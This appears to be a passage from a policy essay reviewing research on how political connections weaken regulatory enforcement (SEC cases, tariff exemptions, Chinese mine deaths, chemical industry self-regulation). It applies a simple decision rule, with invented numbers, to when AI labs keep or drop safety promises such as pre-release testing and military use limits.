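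Heitz and colleagues estimate a slightly larger reduction in fines for companies that backed winning Democrats than for those that backed winning Republicans, but the estimate for Democrats is less precise and not statistically significant. This difference in precision does not support their conclusion that only connections to Republicans help.

### When the agency and the firm belong to different parties

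A firm can also benefit from sharing the politics of the people who run an agency, whether or not it has an ally in Congress. Two studies found such a bias at the SEC, at different stages of enforcement. Steel's *Partisan bias in securities enforcement* followed firms as control of the commission passed from one party to the other. *Partisan Regulatory Actions* (Pandey, Shen and Wu, 2024) assigned each firm to the party that received most of its chief executive's personal donations. It then compared firms that matched the SEC's majority party with firms that did not, using 1,568 investigations and 699 formal actions over accounting.

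| | Steel | Pandey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Bush to Obama for investigations; mainly Obama to Trump for formal actions | 2001 to 2015 |
| Opening an investigation | Little or no effect of party | More likely against firms of the other party |
| Taking formal action | Less likely against firms of the same party | No effect of party |
| Penalty | About 3% lower for firms of the same party, but uncertain | Harsher for firms of the other party |

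The studies may disagree about formal action because their evidence comes from different years. Steel's evidence of bias comes mainly from the 2017 change from Obama to Trump, while Pandey and colleagues' data end in 2015. Commissioners could have become more partisan in between.

The conflict between the two results on investigations is unresolved. The dates cannot explain it, because both studies cover the change from Bush to Obama. Steel's method better accounts for lasting differences between Republican and Democratic firms. But Pandey and colleagues found that investigations of firms from the other party were less likely to end in formal action, as one would expect if staff had opened some of them on weak grounds. They also found that, among firms that had misreported their accounts, the SEC was less likely to investigate those on its own side.

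Steel estimates that a typical increase in political alignment with the SEC cuts the likelihood of enforcement by about 19% or 23%, depending on the method. This assumes a firm with an even chance of becoming a target. Almost no firm faces odds that high, so for most companies the reduction would be much smaller in percentage points.

Agency staff have party loyalties too, not just political appointees. In *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators* (July 2026 draft), Chen, Kalmenovitz and Sosyura examined the politics of 4,500 SEC employees and found four Democrats for every Republican, with an even stronger tilt in senior ranks. The tilt persisted across administrations. When an enforcement attorney and a defendant had different politics, the SEC was less likely to drop the case, and sanctions were heavier. A company close to a Republican president may therefore have allies among the commissioners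 and still face unsympathetic attorneys, who decide much of what the commissioners see.

### Exemptions from tariffs

Officials can also exempt a firm from a rule in advance, so there is no violation to investigate. In 2018, the first Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, which eventually covered about $550 billion of yearly imports. A company could apply for an exemption for each product it imported. The Office of the US Trade Representative, part of the executive branch, decided these applications alone, with little outside oversight.

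Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, analyzed 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies, of which officials approved 1,022, or 14.6%. They compared the outcomes with the companies' political spending in the 2016 election cycle, at least two years before the tariffs, when the companies had no reason to expect them. An increase of one standard deviation in each kind of spending had the following effect on the chance of approval:

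| Spending in the 2016 cycle | Change in points | Chance of approval, starting from 14.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | +3.94 | about 18.5% |
| Lobbying | +2.15 | about 16.8% |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.40 | about 11.2% |

The result for Democratic donations is the most informative. Lobbying might help because it gives officials useful information about a product, but a past gift to a Democrat contains no information about whether an American substitute exists. The pattern could also arise if Republican donors happened to be in industries or states that the administration wanted to protect. It remained when Fotak and colleagues compared companies within the same state and when they left out the industries that donated most.

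This is clearer evidence of punishment than Fazekas and colleagues found in federal contracting, where donations to the opposition carried no clear penalty. One possible reason is that contracting depends on purchasing officers across many agencies, while a single office under the president handled the exemptions.

The process was only partly political. Applications that met the official criteria, such as the lack of a substitute from another country, were more likely to be approved. Each exemption also covered every importer of the product, so a favor to one donor helped the donor's competitors. Fotak and colleagues estimate that without the effect of political spending, officials would have approved about 928 applications, 94 fewer than they did. The 94 is a net figure, after subtracting the applications that failed because a company had funded Democrats.

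Fotak and colleagues ranked the donor companies by how much more they had given to Republicans than to Democrats. When a company in the lower half won an exemption, its share price rose by about 2% over five days. In the upper half, approval brought no gain, presumably because investors had already expected it. The lower half had only 85 approvals, so the 2% estimate is not very precise.

The Commerce Department ran a separate exemption program for steel and aluminum tariffs, with oversight from an inspector general, and published the applications for comment. Across 14,671 requests, Fotak and colleagues found no link between political spending and approval. Oversight is a plausible reason, but the department also approved 89% of the requests, which left officials few opportunities to favor anyone.

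All of these estimates come from the first Trump administration. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Fotak and colleagues wrote that they were only starting to obtain data on the few exemptions granted under Biden. Steel's evidence of bias in formal action also depends mainly on Trump's first term. Both studies are therefore more relevant to the present administration than an average over many decades would be. But they cannot establish how it treats its opponents, because the officials are different and companies have had years to adjust their donations to what they learned in the first term.

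### Why connected firms get more questions

Evidence from another part of the SEC points the other way. Its Division of Corporation Finance must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. Reviewers with concerns send a comment letter, and the company must reply. The insurer AIG, for example, filed its annual report on February 20, 2014, and received a letter on April 29. It replied two weeks later, and the SEC closed the review on June 4. Most reviews end with an explanation or a change to future filings, but a few lead to a restatement or a referral to the enforcement division.

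Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017) found in *Is the SEC captured?* that companies making political contributions had a 38.5% chance of receiving an SEC comment letter, compared with 33.7% for similar companies that made none. The letters to connected companies also raised more issues, took more rounds to resolve and involved more senior staff. Companies that lobbied the SEC directly, or were top donors to the legislators overseeing it, were especially likely to receive a letter.

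Heese and colleagues think reviewers probably treat political connections as a warning sign. If reviewers then get companies to fix problems early, fewer problems will be left for the enforcement division, and connected firms will face fewer formal actions. Correia's result would then be evidence of good supervision rather than influence.

Although every company in Correia's sample had already published accounts that needed correcting, closer review could still have led to fewer penalties for connected companies, because comment letters sometimes produce restatements. If reviewers caught connected companies' errors while they were still small, those companies' restatements would be less serious and would deserve fewer penalties. The timing is a bigger obstacle to this explanation. Correia's restatements run from 1996 to 2006, while the letters that Heese and colleagues studied date from 2005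 to 2012. The law requiring regular reviews passed only in 2002, and closer review in later years cannot explain leniency in the 1990s.

Publicity may also matter. Pandey and colleagues cite Hutton, Shu and Zheng (2022), who attribute the additional letters to the SEC's practice, since 2004, of publishing its correspondence with companies. Reviewers who know that outsiders will read their letters have a reason not to go easy on a well-connected company. The commissioners vote on enforcement cases in closed meetings, so the SEC could be strict in its letters but lenient in enforcement.

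Regulatory scrutiny may also lead companies to build political connections. In *Lobbying Against Enforcement*, Steel found that an SEC investigation causes politically active companies to raise their lobbying spending by about 32% on average and to redirect their PAC donations toward incumbents, party leaders and committee leaders. About half of SEC investigations involve a company that lobbies, more than double the share of all companies that lobby. Heese and colleagues measured connections in the same period as the letters, so some companies in their sample may have become politically active because regulators were already questioning them.

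They tried to rule this out by predicting each company's political spending from that of other companies in its industry and size group. This may not work well, because the SEC sometimes investigates a whole industry at once, and Steel found that these sweeps also drive up lobbying. A company and its competitors may therefore be spending more for the same reason. Another check by Heese and colleagues, based on voter turnout in each state, avoids this problem and gives the same result, but turnout is only loosely related to what a company spends on politics.

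The findings on letters and on formal actions are therefore compatible. Companies under scrutiny spend more on politics, which makes connected companies look heavily supervised, and the spending may then help them when the commissioners vote. Heese and colleagues considered whether only the enforcement stage is open to influence, but thought this could not explain why connected companies receive more letters. Steel's finding explains why they do. Early correction is also a possible explanation, at least for the SEC's accounting cases after 2004.

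Early review explains the other evidence of leniency much less well. The executives whom Fulmer and colleagues studied had already committed fraud, so early review had not prevented it. The Clean Air Act results are even harder to explain this way. If regulators had quietly persuaded connected companies to fix their problems before a fine became necessary, the air around their factories should have been cleaner, but monitors detected no sign that it was.

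## Do protected firms behave less safely?

Lenient enforcement makes people less safe only if firms respond to it by taking fewer precautions. The clearest evidence that they do comes from China, where companies run by former officials had two to three times as many worker deaths per employee as other companies. The American evidence is thinner. In the Clean Air Act study by Heitz and colleagues, connected companies did not clearly pollute more, but they typically saved too little in fines to have much reason to do so.

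Firms do respond to larger changes in what an accident will cost them. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* examined American mines after a disaster elsewhere in the same state, which raises the cost of any future accident. By the second year, accident rates had fallen by 18% to 80% and productivity by 11%. By the usual valuations of lives and injuries, the lost output was worth about 2.5 times as much as the added safety. A mine no longer under this pressure therefore has a lot to gain by relaxing its safety measures.

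### Worker deaths in China

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied listed Chinese companies in mining, oil, chemicals, metals and construction from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as connected if a top executive had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or had held a provincial or national post of at least that rank. They found 1,332 worker deaths in company reports, government records and newspapers. Connected companies had 84 deaths per million workers each year, compared with 24 at other companies.

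Some of that gap reflects size and industry, since connected companies are larger and construction firms are especially likely to hire former officials. A better comparison uses only companies that gained or lost a connected executive during those six years. In that sample, connected and unconnected companies are about the same size.

| Companies whose status changed | Years with a connected executive | Other years |
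|---|---|---|
| Deaths per million workers | about 90 | 39 |
| Press report of a major safety violation, in years without a death | 0% | 4.6% |
| Press report of a major safety violation, in years with a death | 16% | 15.8% |
| Fine for pollution | 7.1% | 17.0% |

The 90 is the 39 for other years plus the estimated effect of a connection, about 50. Comparing each company with itself over time gives nearly the same estimate.

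The second and third rows suggest that connections keep inspectors away before an accident but give no protection after one. The second row is weak evidence, though, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine, and connected companies may instead be better at keeping inspections out of the newspapers.

It is harder to find another explanation for the deaths themselves. Connected companies also had over three times as many accidents that killed three or more people, which are difficult for anyone to hide, so more honest reporting probably doesn't explain the difference. Their higher profits are evidence against bad management by former officials. Neither sales nor employment rose with a connection, which makes it less likely that companies hired former mayors because they were about to expand into riskier work. Fisman and Wang still warn against firm causal claims,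 because no near-random event, such as a close election, determined which companies hired an official.

The sums involved make it plausible that one executive could change a company's safety so quickly. China requires construction firms to set aside 2% of project costs for safety, and chemical firms set aside about 0.7% of revenue. Among the companies whose status changed, the return on assets was about one percentage point higher in connected years, and skipping much of the required safety spending could account for a good part of that difference. Mines and chemical plants also need approval from dozens of offices before they can open, and a former mayor can speed up those approvals before the safeguards are in place.

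### When officials' promotion depends on safety

Fisman and Wang explain the pattern with a model of an inspector's choice. Suppose a firm that skimps on safety has a 10% chance of a fatal accident each year. Its chance of having one within two years is 19%, which is 10% in the first year plus 10% of the remaining 90% in the second. If a fatal accident would do 100 units of damage to the inspector's career, ignoring a firm that is certainly skimping carries an expected damage of 19 units.

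Inspecting an ordinary firm costs the inspector 5 units of effort, so it is worth doing once the chance that the firm is skimping exceeds 5/19, or about 26%. Inspecting a firm run by a former mayor costs 30, because the mayor can make trouble. That is more than 19, so the inspector stays away even if the firm is certain to be skimping. In general, the inspector acts only when the chance of skimping exceeds

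*a* / [*p*(2 − *p*)*D*],

where *a* is the cost of inspecting, *p* is the yearly chance of an accident at a firm that skimps, and *D* is the damage to the inspector's career. If *D* doubles to 200, the expected cost of ignoring the firm rises from 19 to 38, and even the mayor's firm can expect a visit.

Some Chinese provinces raised *D*. In 2004 the central government began setting a ceiling on workplace deaths for each province, and provinces began to pass "No safety, no promotion" rules, which blocked the promotion of officials who missed their targets. By mid-2014, 20 of 31 provinces had such a rule. In provinces that adopted one during the study period, the death rate afterward was 86% lower at connected companies and 30% lower at others. Deaths were falling across the whole sample, so the rules may not have caused any of the 30% drop. But connected companies had about 79 more deaths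 per million workers than unconnected ones where no rule was in force, and the gap was close to zero where one was.

Provinces with a lot of coal mining were more likely to adopt the rules, and Fisman and Wang treat the result as suggestive. A rule that punishes officials for deaths also gives them a reason to hide deaths, which is easy to do at a company run by their former boss.

Fisman and Wang suspect that, under these rules, connected companies began using their influence to escape pollution regulation instead. Where the rules were in force, connected companies were about 15 percentage points less likely than others to receive a pollution fine. Without the rules, there was almost no difference. But a company can also avoid fines by polluting less, and the estimate is no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Wang compare each company with itself over time.

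### Spending as a warning to the regulator

Correia suggested that the SEC may avoid connected firms because it expects trouble from them. Any firm can take a dispute with an agency to Congress, but the agency doesn't know in advance which firms would do so. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argue that a regulator can infer from companies' political spending which ones will fight.

Suppose one company stands to lose $50 million in a dispute with its regulator and another stands to lose $1 million. Spending $2 million on politics makes sense only for the first, so the agency can tell from the spending which company is likely to resist. The agency then concentrates its effort on the other one. The first company expects fewer inspections, so it takes less care to comply.

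Gordon and Hafer studied 63 privately operated American nuclear plants, using the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspection data and the political spending of the plants' parent companies. They found strong evidence that large donors complied less and that the commission monitored them less. Violation records can therefore make these plants look safer than they are, since a plant with fewer inspections has fewer chances to be caught. However, the study concerns compliance rather than accidents, and a breach of the rules at a nuclear plant seldom leads to an accident.

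Their model also predicts that a company will cut its political spending once it has a problem that the public can see, and the data offer qualified support for this. Presumably the agency then has to act even if the company is ready to fight, so spending money to warn it off would achieve nothing. Steel finds that companies lobby more when the SEC investigates them. This need not contradict the model, because SEC investigations are usually confidential and the company can still gain by discouraging formal action.

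A regulator can be lenient toward powerful firms without being controlled by them. In a later study of coal mines, *Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture*, Gordon and Hafer (2014) proposed that an agency might be lenient toward a firm only while it meets certain conditions. Such leniency could be compatible with good conduct, but an outsider who sees only that the firm wasn't penalized cannot tell it from a favor.

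### Do connected firms have more to lose?

There are good reasons to expect connected firms to be safer. Former officials attract publicity, so a fatal accident at their company may require a stronger response. They may also care more about workers than a typical executive. Heese and colleagues found that the SEC questioned politically active companies more often than others.

The connected Chinese companies did have more to lose from a fatal accident. In the 30 trading days after one, their shares fell by over 8% relative to those of other companies, and the following year their profits were no longer higher. Of the connected companies where someone had died, 45% still had a connected executive a year later, compared with 64% of those with no deaths.

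Yet this did not make them safer. One reason may be that the executives who took the risks suffered few consequences. In 19 of the 26 cases in which a company lost its connection in the year after a fatal accident, the departing executives found another high-level job at a company. The harm fell on the workers who died and on shareholders, whose shares lost value. The prospect of a scandal is therefore a poor substitute for inspections, at least where executives can expect to find another high-level job.

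### Responsible Care, a promise without penalties

The firms discussed so far were evading rules that others had written, but AI labs also make their own promises. The closest well-studied parallel is Responsible Care, a program that the American chemical industry's trade association adopted in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and favorable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

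The association required its members to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste continually but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in the office. Each member graded its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. By the late 1990s the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

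King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical's emissions by toxicity and compared each facility's total with the level expected for its size and line of business. Before the industry's self-regulation program started, the firms that would join it were dirtier than comparable firms, which would make sense if firms with poor records benefit most from a good label. After it started, non-members' yearly rate of emission reduction increased by about 11 percentage points, while members' increased by only about 2.

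That difference remained when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself. In a second test, which measured improvement relative to similar facilities, members' slower progress was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment. Their more cautious conclusion is that members did not improve faster than non-members. They suggest that the program may have helped the industry mainly by turning public attention toward firms that had not joined.

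Slower progress could also mean that the firms facing the hardest cleanup were the ones that joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking at a company's other plants. If a New Jersey regulator puts pressure on Dow's plant there, Dow has more reason to join the program, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up the Louisiana plant. Differences in membership that arise this way should have little to do with how hard that plant is to clean.

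The study found no reduction in pollution per employee at members' plants, and in several versions of the analysis, toxic air pollution per employee was 7% to 9% higher than at comparable plants. The average plant was improving by about 6% a year, so membership would have offset roughly a year's progress. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up the company's other plants. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001.

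The program looks much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66, which would be a reduction of about 15% from the same starting point. Matching cannot adjust for hidden differences between firms, while the larger estimate assumes that pressure over pollution affects accidents only by leading firms to join. Even the smaller reduction would save the industry $180 million a year.

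The same program could prevent accidents but leave pollution unchanged because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas the neighbors breathe most of the pollution. The company therefore has a reason to follow advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks.

### What outside certification added

The industry responded to its critics by changing the program. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry cited a new management system that had replaced the old codes and a mandatory security program with outside verification. From 2005, every member also had to obtain third-party certification.

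Neither of the two studies of this change found a benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest improvement. But it would not be surprising if certification did little, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste even if its waste is not falling.

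Members did benefit from the program. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to other companies after the industry set up the program. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, found that federal workplace safety inspectors made fewer planned visits to members, and possibly went easier on them. Planned visits matter here because a facility's current performance does not trigger them. A voluntary promise can therefore bring a firm some of the same leniency as a political connection.

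Lighter inspection is reasonable if the promise identifies the safer firms. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification* (Foster and Gutierrez, 2016) found that plants with lower compliance costs were more likely to obtain certification under Mexico's Clean Industry Program. The authorities seem to have used the certificates to decide where to send inspectors, and they inspected more overall. American officials had less reason to trust a Responsible Care member, because dirtier firms were more likely to join.

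### What carries over to AI labs

Gordon and Hafer's argument applies most easily to AI labs because it requires only a regulator with limited resources and a company that can make enforcement expensive. A lab that spends heavily on politics may discourage an investigation without asking anyone for a favor. Chemical companies chose their own targets under Responsible Care, much as labs do in their safety frameworks. California now fines large developers that break their own frameworks, which the chemical association never did to its members. But a fine deters a lab only if the lab expects the state to impose it.

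Fisman and Wang had more than a thousand deaths to count, and King and Lenox had yearly emissions from thousands of facilities. There is no comparable data for AI labs, because most of the harms that safety frameworks address, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design, have not happened. A careless lab and a careful one can therefore both have a record of zero harms. Researchers can check whether a lab ran its tests and published the results, but following procedures may be a poor guide to safety. In the chemical industry, only emissions data revealed that members with the right procedures were no cleaner.

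China's promotion rules would be hard to copy for the same reason. Officials can be held accountable for the number of miners who die in their province, but there is no comparable number for catastrophes that a lab has avoided. They could instead be held accountable for missed inspections or late incident reports, which would at least give them a reason to monitor the labs. And if labs lose their protection only after a disaster, as the Chinese companies did, the correction will come too late to prevent the disasters that matter most.

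Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the institute. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the outcome.

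The nuclear operators were few, as the leading labs are, but regulation shielded them from much of the competition that the labs face. An operator could close a plant for repairs without losing its customers to a rival. The commission's backing is not guaranteed either. Gordon and Hafer found evidence that it watched big donors less closely, and CNN's Nilsen reported in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has...* that it was proposing large cuts to its inspection hours as it reorganized to carry out President Trump's executive orders. Those cuts would leave more of the checking to the industry.

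## When does it pay a connected firm to keep a costly safety promise?

A firm that cares only about profit keeps a promise when breaking it would cost more than keeping it. Political connections can reduce what the firm loses by breaking a promise that the authorities enforce, but they can also make it safer to keep one that the authorities dislike. A connected lab might therefore skip a test it had promised to run, yet still refuse to let the army use its model for surveillance.

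### A decision rule

The firm keeps its promise if

*V* + *pF* > *C* + *qL*,

where

- *V* is what the promise is worth to the firm through its reputation, staff and customers;
- *p* is the chance that the authorities penalize the firm if it breaks the promise;
- *F* is what that penalty would cost;
- *C* is the firm's own cost of keeping the promise, such as a delayed release;
- *q* is the chance that the government retaliates if the firm keeps the promise;
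- *L* is what the retaliation would cost, mainly in lost contracts.

All amounts are in the same units, and the two probabilities are the firm's own estimates. The harm the promise prevents counts only to the extent that the firm itself would suffer it.

*V* can include less obvious benefits. Innes and Sam (2008) list motives for cutting pollution voluntarily, such as avoiding liability and boycotts, facing fewer inspections, and encouraging stricter standards that raise rivals' costs. *V* matters a great deal for AI labs because, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), enforcement under industry self-regulation depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies rather than on government action.

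Evidence from pollution cases suggests that reputation alone is a weak deterrent. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lose market value when they violate environmental laws, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them, so little of the loss can be attributed to a damaged reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed this result and found the same in more recent data.

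A likely reason is that pollution harms a factory's neighbors, who are mostly not its customers. A promise that protects the general public from a catastrophe also mostly benefits people who are not the lab's customers. *V* may be larger for a use limit that a lab's own engineers or customers care about.

### Two examples with invented numbers

Suppose a lab has promised to test each model for dangerous abilities before release. Keeping the promise costs 100 and is worth 40 in reputation. Breaking it carries a penalty of 250, which the lab expects to pay with probability 0.3. The government doesn't mind the tests, so *q* is zero. Now suppose connections halve the probability of a penalty.

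A second promise is a use limit that the government wants removed. It costs the lab 20 in lost sales and is worth 60 in reputation. No law requires it, so *p* is zero, but contracts worth 200 are at risk. A lab without connections faces a 0.5 chance of retaliation, and a well-connected one faces 0.1.

| Promise and lab | Value of keeping it (*V* + *pF*) | Cost of keeping it (*C* + *qL*) | Decision |
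|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, no connections | 40 + 0.3 × 250 = 115 | 100 | Keep |
| Testing, well connected | 40 + 0.15 × 250 = 77.5 | 100 | Drop |
| Use limit, no connections | 60 | 20 + 0.5 × 200 = 120 | Drop |
| Use limit, well connected | 60 | 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 40 | Keep |

The same connections make the lab drop its testing promise and keep its use limit. Whether political connections help or hurt a safety commitment therefore depends on what the government wants from that particular promise.

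The lab stops testing once the chance of a penalty falls below 0.24, a reduction of a fifth. Halving the chance is at the high end of the evidence on enforcement. A reduction of 4.4%, the typical effect on total fines in the Clean Air Act study, would lower the value of keeping the promise only from 115 to about 112, so the lab would keep testing. Modest leniency changes the decision only if the lab was already close to dropping the promise. If *V* were zero, as the pollution studies suggest it might be, the lab would not run the tests even without connections, because keeping the promise would be worth 75 and cost 100.

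Connections also have to be with officials who can influence enforcement. A White House ally can do little about a fine from California for breaking a safety framework. A lab with federal connections could therefore become careless about promises that only federal agencies would police, while remaining careful about those California can enforce.

The second example leaves out that connected firms usually win more government business and so have more to lose. Suppose the well-connected lab has contracts worth 600 instead of 200. Even at a 0.1 chance of retaliation, its use limit costs 20 + 60 = 80, more than the 60 it is worth, so the lab drops it. At that probability, the lab keeps the limit only if its contracts are worth less than 400. A connection protects a use limit only if it reduces the risk of retaliation by a larger factor than it increases the business at risk.

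### When the government pays for a broken promise

So far the government has only made threats, but it can also offer rewards. *Politicians and Firms* (Shleifer and Vishny 1994) models a bargain between a politician and a manager. The politician wants the firm to employ people it doesn't need, because those people will be grateful voters. The manager wants a subsidy. They can make a deal even if the firm is privately owned. If the manager controls hiring, then without a deal there are no extra workers and no subsidy, but both sides can do better by agreeing on some of each.

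The politician can be generous because the subsidy is public money. In the model, a subsidy of *T* burdens the politician by less than *T*, because the politician only has to get the treasury and the taxpayers to accept it.

The same logic applies if the politician wants the lab to remove a use limit instead of hiring more people. In the second example, the limit is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the lab when nobody threatens it. Suppose an official offers new contracts that would earn the lab a profit of 50, at a political loss to the official of 15. If removing the limit is worth 30 to the official, the official gains 15 and the lab gains 10, so the lab drops the limit without any retaliation. The right side of the rule therefore needs another term for whatever the government would pay the lab to drop the promise.

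A well-connected lab is likely to get the better offers, so its connections may lead it to give up the use limit they were supposed to protect. Desai and Olofsgård (2011) make a related argument about firms in developing countries in *The Costs of Political Influence*, using a model in which influential firms must give something in return for favors. A lab can't rely on good terms with the government to protect its use limit if it has to give up the limit to stay on those terms.

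Who controls the decision also matters. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a politician who controls hiring, for example through regulation, can make the firm spend all its profits on unneeded workers. A profitable private firm then suffers more than a state-owned one, because its owners have more for the politician to take. Similarly, a lab that can freely refuse a contract can demand payment for dropping its use limit, but a government that can also shut the lab out of other business can get the limit removed for much less.

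These bargains are unreliable. Shleifer and Vishny point out that a politician who has taken a bribe to drop a demand can make the same demand again, and the manager can't enforce the deal in court. Legal but informal understandings have the same weakness. A lab that has won an official's tolerance for its use limit may have to win it again next year, or from the official's successor.

### Promises that keep a law away

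A voluntary promise can also pay for itself by making a law less likely. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that political campaigns are costly for consumers. Suppose a pollution law would be worth 50 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 40. They will campaign unless the industry cleans up enough on its own that the law would bring them only another 35. That cleanup gives consumers a benefit worth 15, and the industry avoids a law that might have cost it far more than the cleanup.

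Maxwell and colleagues used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals where that threat grew. This supports the theory, but growing membership may also mean that a company's customers and workers care more about pollution, which would give the company a reason to clean up even if no law were possible.

Connections make this kind of promise less valuable. Suppose that in the testing example, 30 of the 40 in reputation comes from making a stricter law 10 percentage points less likely, when that law would cost the lab 300. If the lab's allies in Congress can block the law anyway, *V* falls to 10. Testing is then worth 10 + 75 = 85, less than its cost of 100, so the lab drops the promise even though the chance of a penalty hasn't changed.

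Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that voluntary agreements between government and industry may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already made stronger ones impossible. In that case, the agreement doesn't prevent a law, because none would have passed.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord, which calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, has features of both accounts. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it followed an alarming run of safety failures and left open the possibility of later laws. This is what one would expect if the companies wanted to prevent stricter rules. But the accord is voluntary and has no penalties,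 which fits Lyon's account better.

The companies' future behavior should help distinguish the two explanations. If they are trying to prevent a law, they should take the accord more seriously when Congress gets closer to passing one and lose interest when a law becomes less likely. If Lyon's account is right, the accord should have little effect until opposition to a law weakens.

### A real use limit

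The second example resembles a February 2026 dispute in which the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of its Claude models. Anthropic kept two restrictions, which *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes as prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 the Secretary of War designated the company a supply chain risk. This is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it allows the government to exclude it.

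The contract was a small part of *L*. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) puts the contract's ceiling at $200 million, but the Pentagon had also threatened to stop companies that work with the government from working with Anthropic.

Anthropic kept its limits despite an explicit threat. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) leaves open whether it did so out of genuine commitment, for commercial positioning or in the hope of a negotiated compromise. The decision rule fits all three motives. Commitment and positioning would both make *V* large, and a company that expected a compromise would have thought *q* was smaller than it looked.

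The rule can explain any single decision after the fact, given a suitable guess at *V*. It is therefore informative only for comparing cases, such as two labs that face the same demand, or one lab before and after its connections changed.

### Four predictions

Connections should weaken promises that depend on enforcement. Well-connected labs should be more likely than others to skip tests or withhold results that an agency could penalize them for, and a lab's compliance should get worse after its allies take office. If well-connected labs kept these promises as reliably as their rivals did when it was costly, that would count against the prediction. So would finding that a lab had dropped the promise before it gained its connections. It would also be a bad sign if well-connected labs were equally quick to abandon promises that no authority had ever enforced, because leniency cannot explain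 that. (They might still have abandoned those promises because they no longer feared a law.)

Political connections should help a lab keep safety promises that the government dislikes. When officials ask several labs to remove the same use limit, the well-connected ones should be more likely to keep it and less likely to suffer for doing so. The clearest evidence against this would be a well-connected lab removing the limit when a poorly connected one refused. That would fit Shleifer and Vishny's bargain better than the idea that connections protect a lab. The comparison has to account for how easily the government could replace each lab's model, because officials will hesitate to punish a supplier they need, whatever its politics.

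Use limits should disappear first at labs whose government contracts are large relative to the rest of their business. Suppose a lab is ten times the size of the one in the second example, with a limit that costs it 200 and is worth 600, but has the same 200 in government contracts. Even if retaliation were certain, keeping the limit would cost 400 in total, less than the 600 it is worth, so the lab would keep it. If labs with little government revenue gave up their limits before labs with a lot of it, that would count against this prediction. However, government revenue can understate a lab's dependence if many of its private customers are government contractors.

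Competition should erode all promises, whatever a lab's political connections, because keeping a promise costs more when rivals move faster. If *C* rises from 100 to 120 in the testing example, the lab without connections drops the promise too. If *C* rises from 20 to 45 in the other example, the well-connected lab gives up its use limit, because 45 + 20 is more than 60. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes this process among the labs, which can revise their commitments on their own and have a market incentive to follow when one lowers its standards.

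*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing toward AI that surpasses human scientists. In the main scenario, under a rule that binds every lab, another month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the cumulative risk of catastrophe by at least 0.25%, the monthly cost of waiting for the profits. A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which triples the required reduction to 0.75%. The fear of losing the market to a rival adds 7.5 percentage points, so the lab accepts the delay only if it reduces the risk by about 8.3%, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

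If one lab slows down to the pace of the common rule anyway, its rivals cut the share of their computing power devoted to making models more capable from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three labs slowed down. One lab slowing down alone achieves only about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

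These numbers illustrate the argument but don't test it. The 75% is an assumption, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that the labs would race at a preset speed. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, so a lab can't gain business by being careful.

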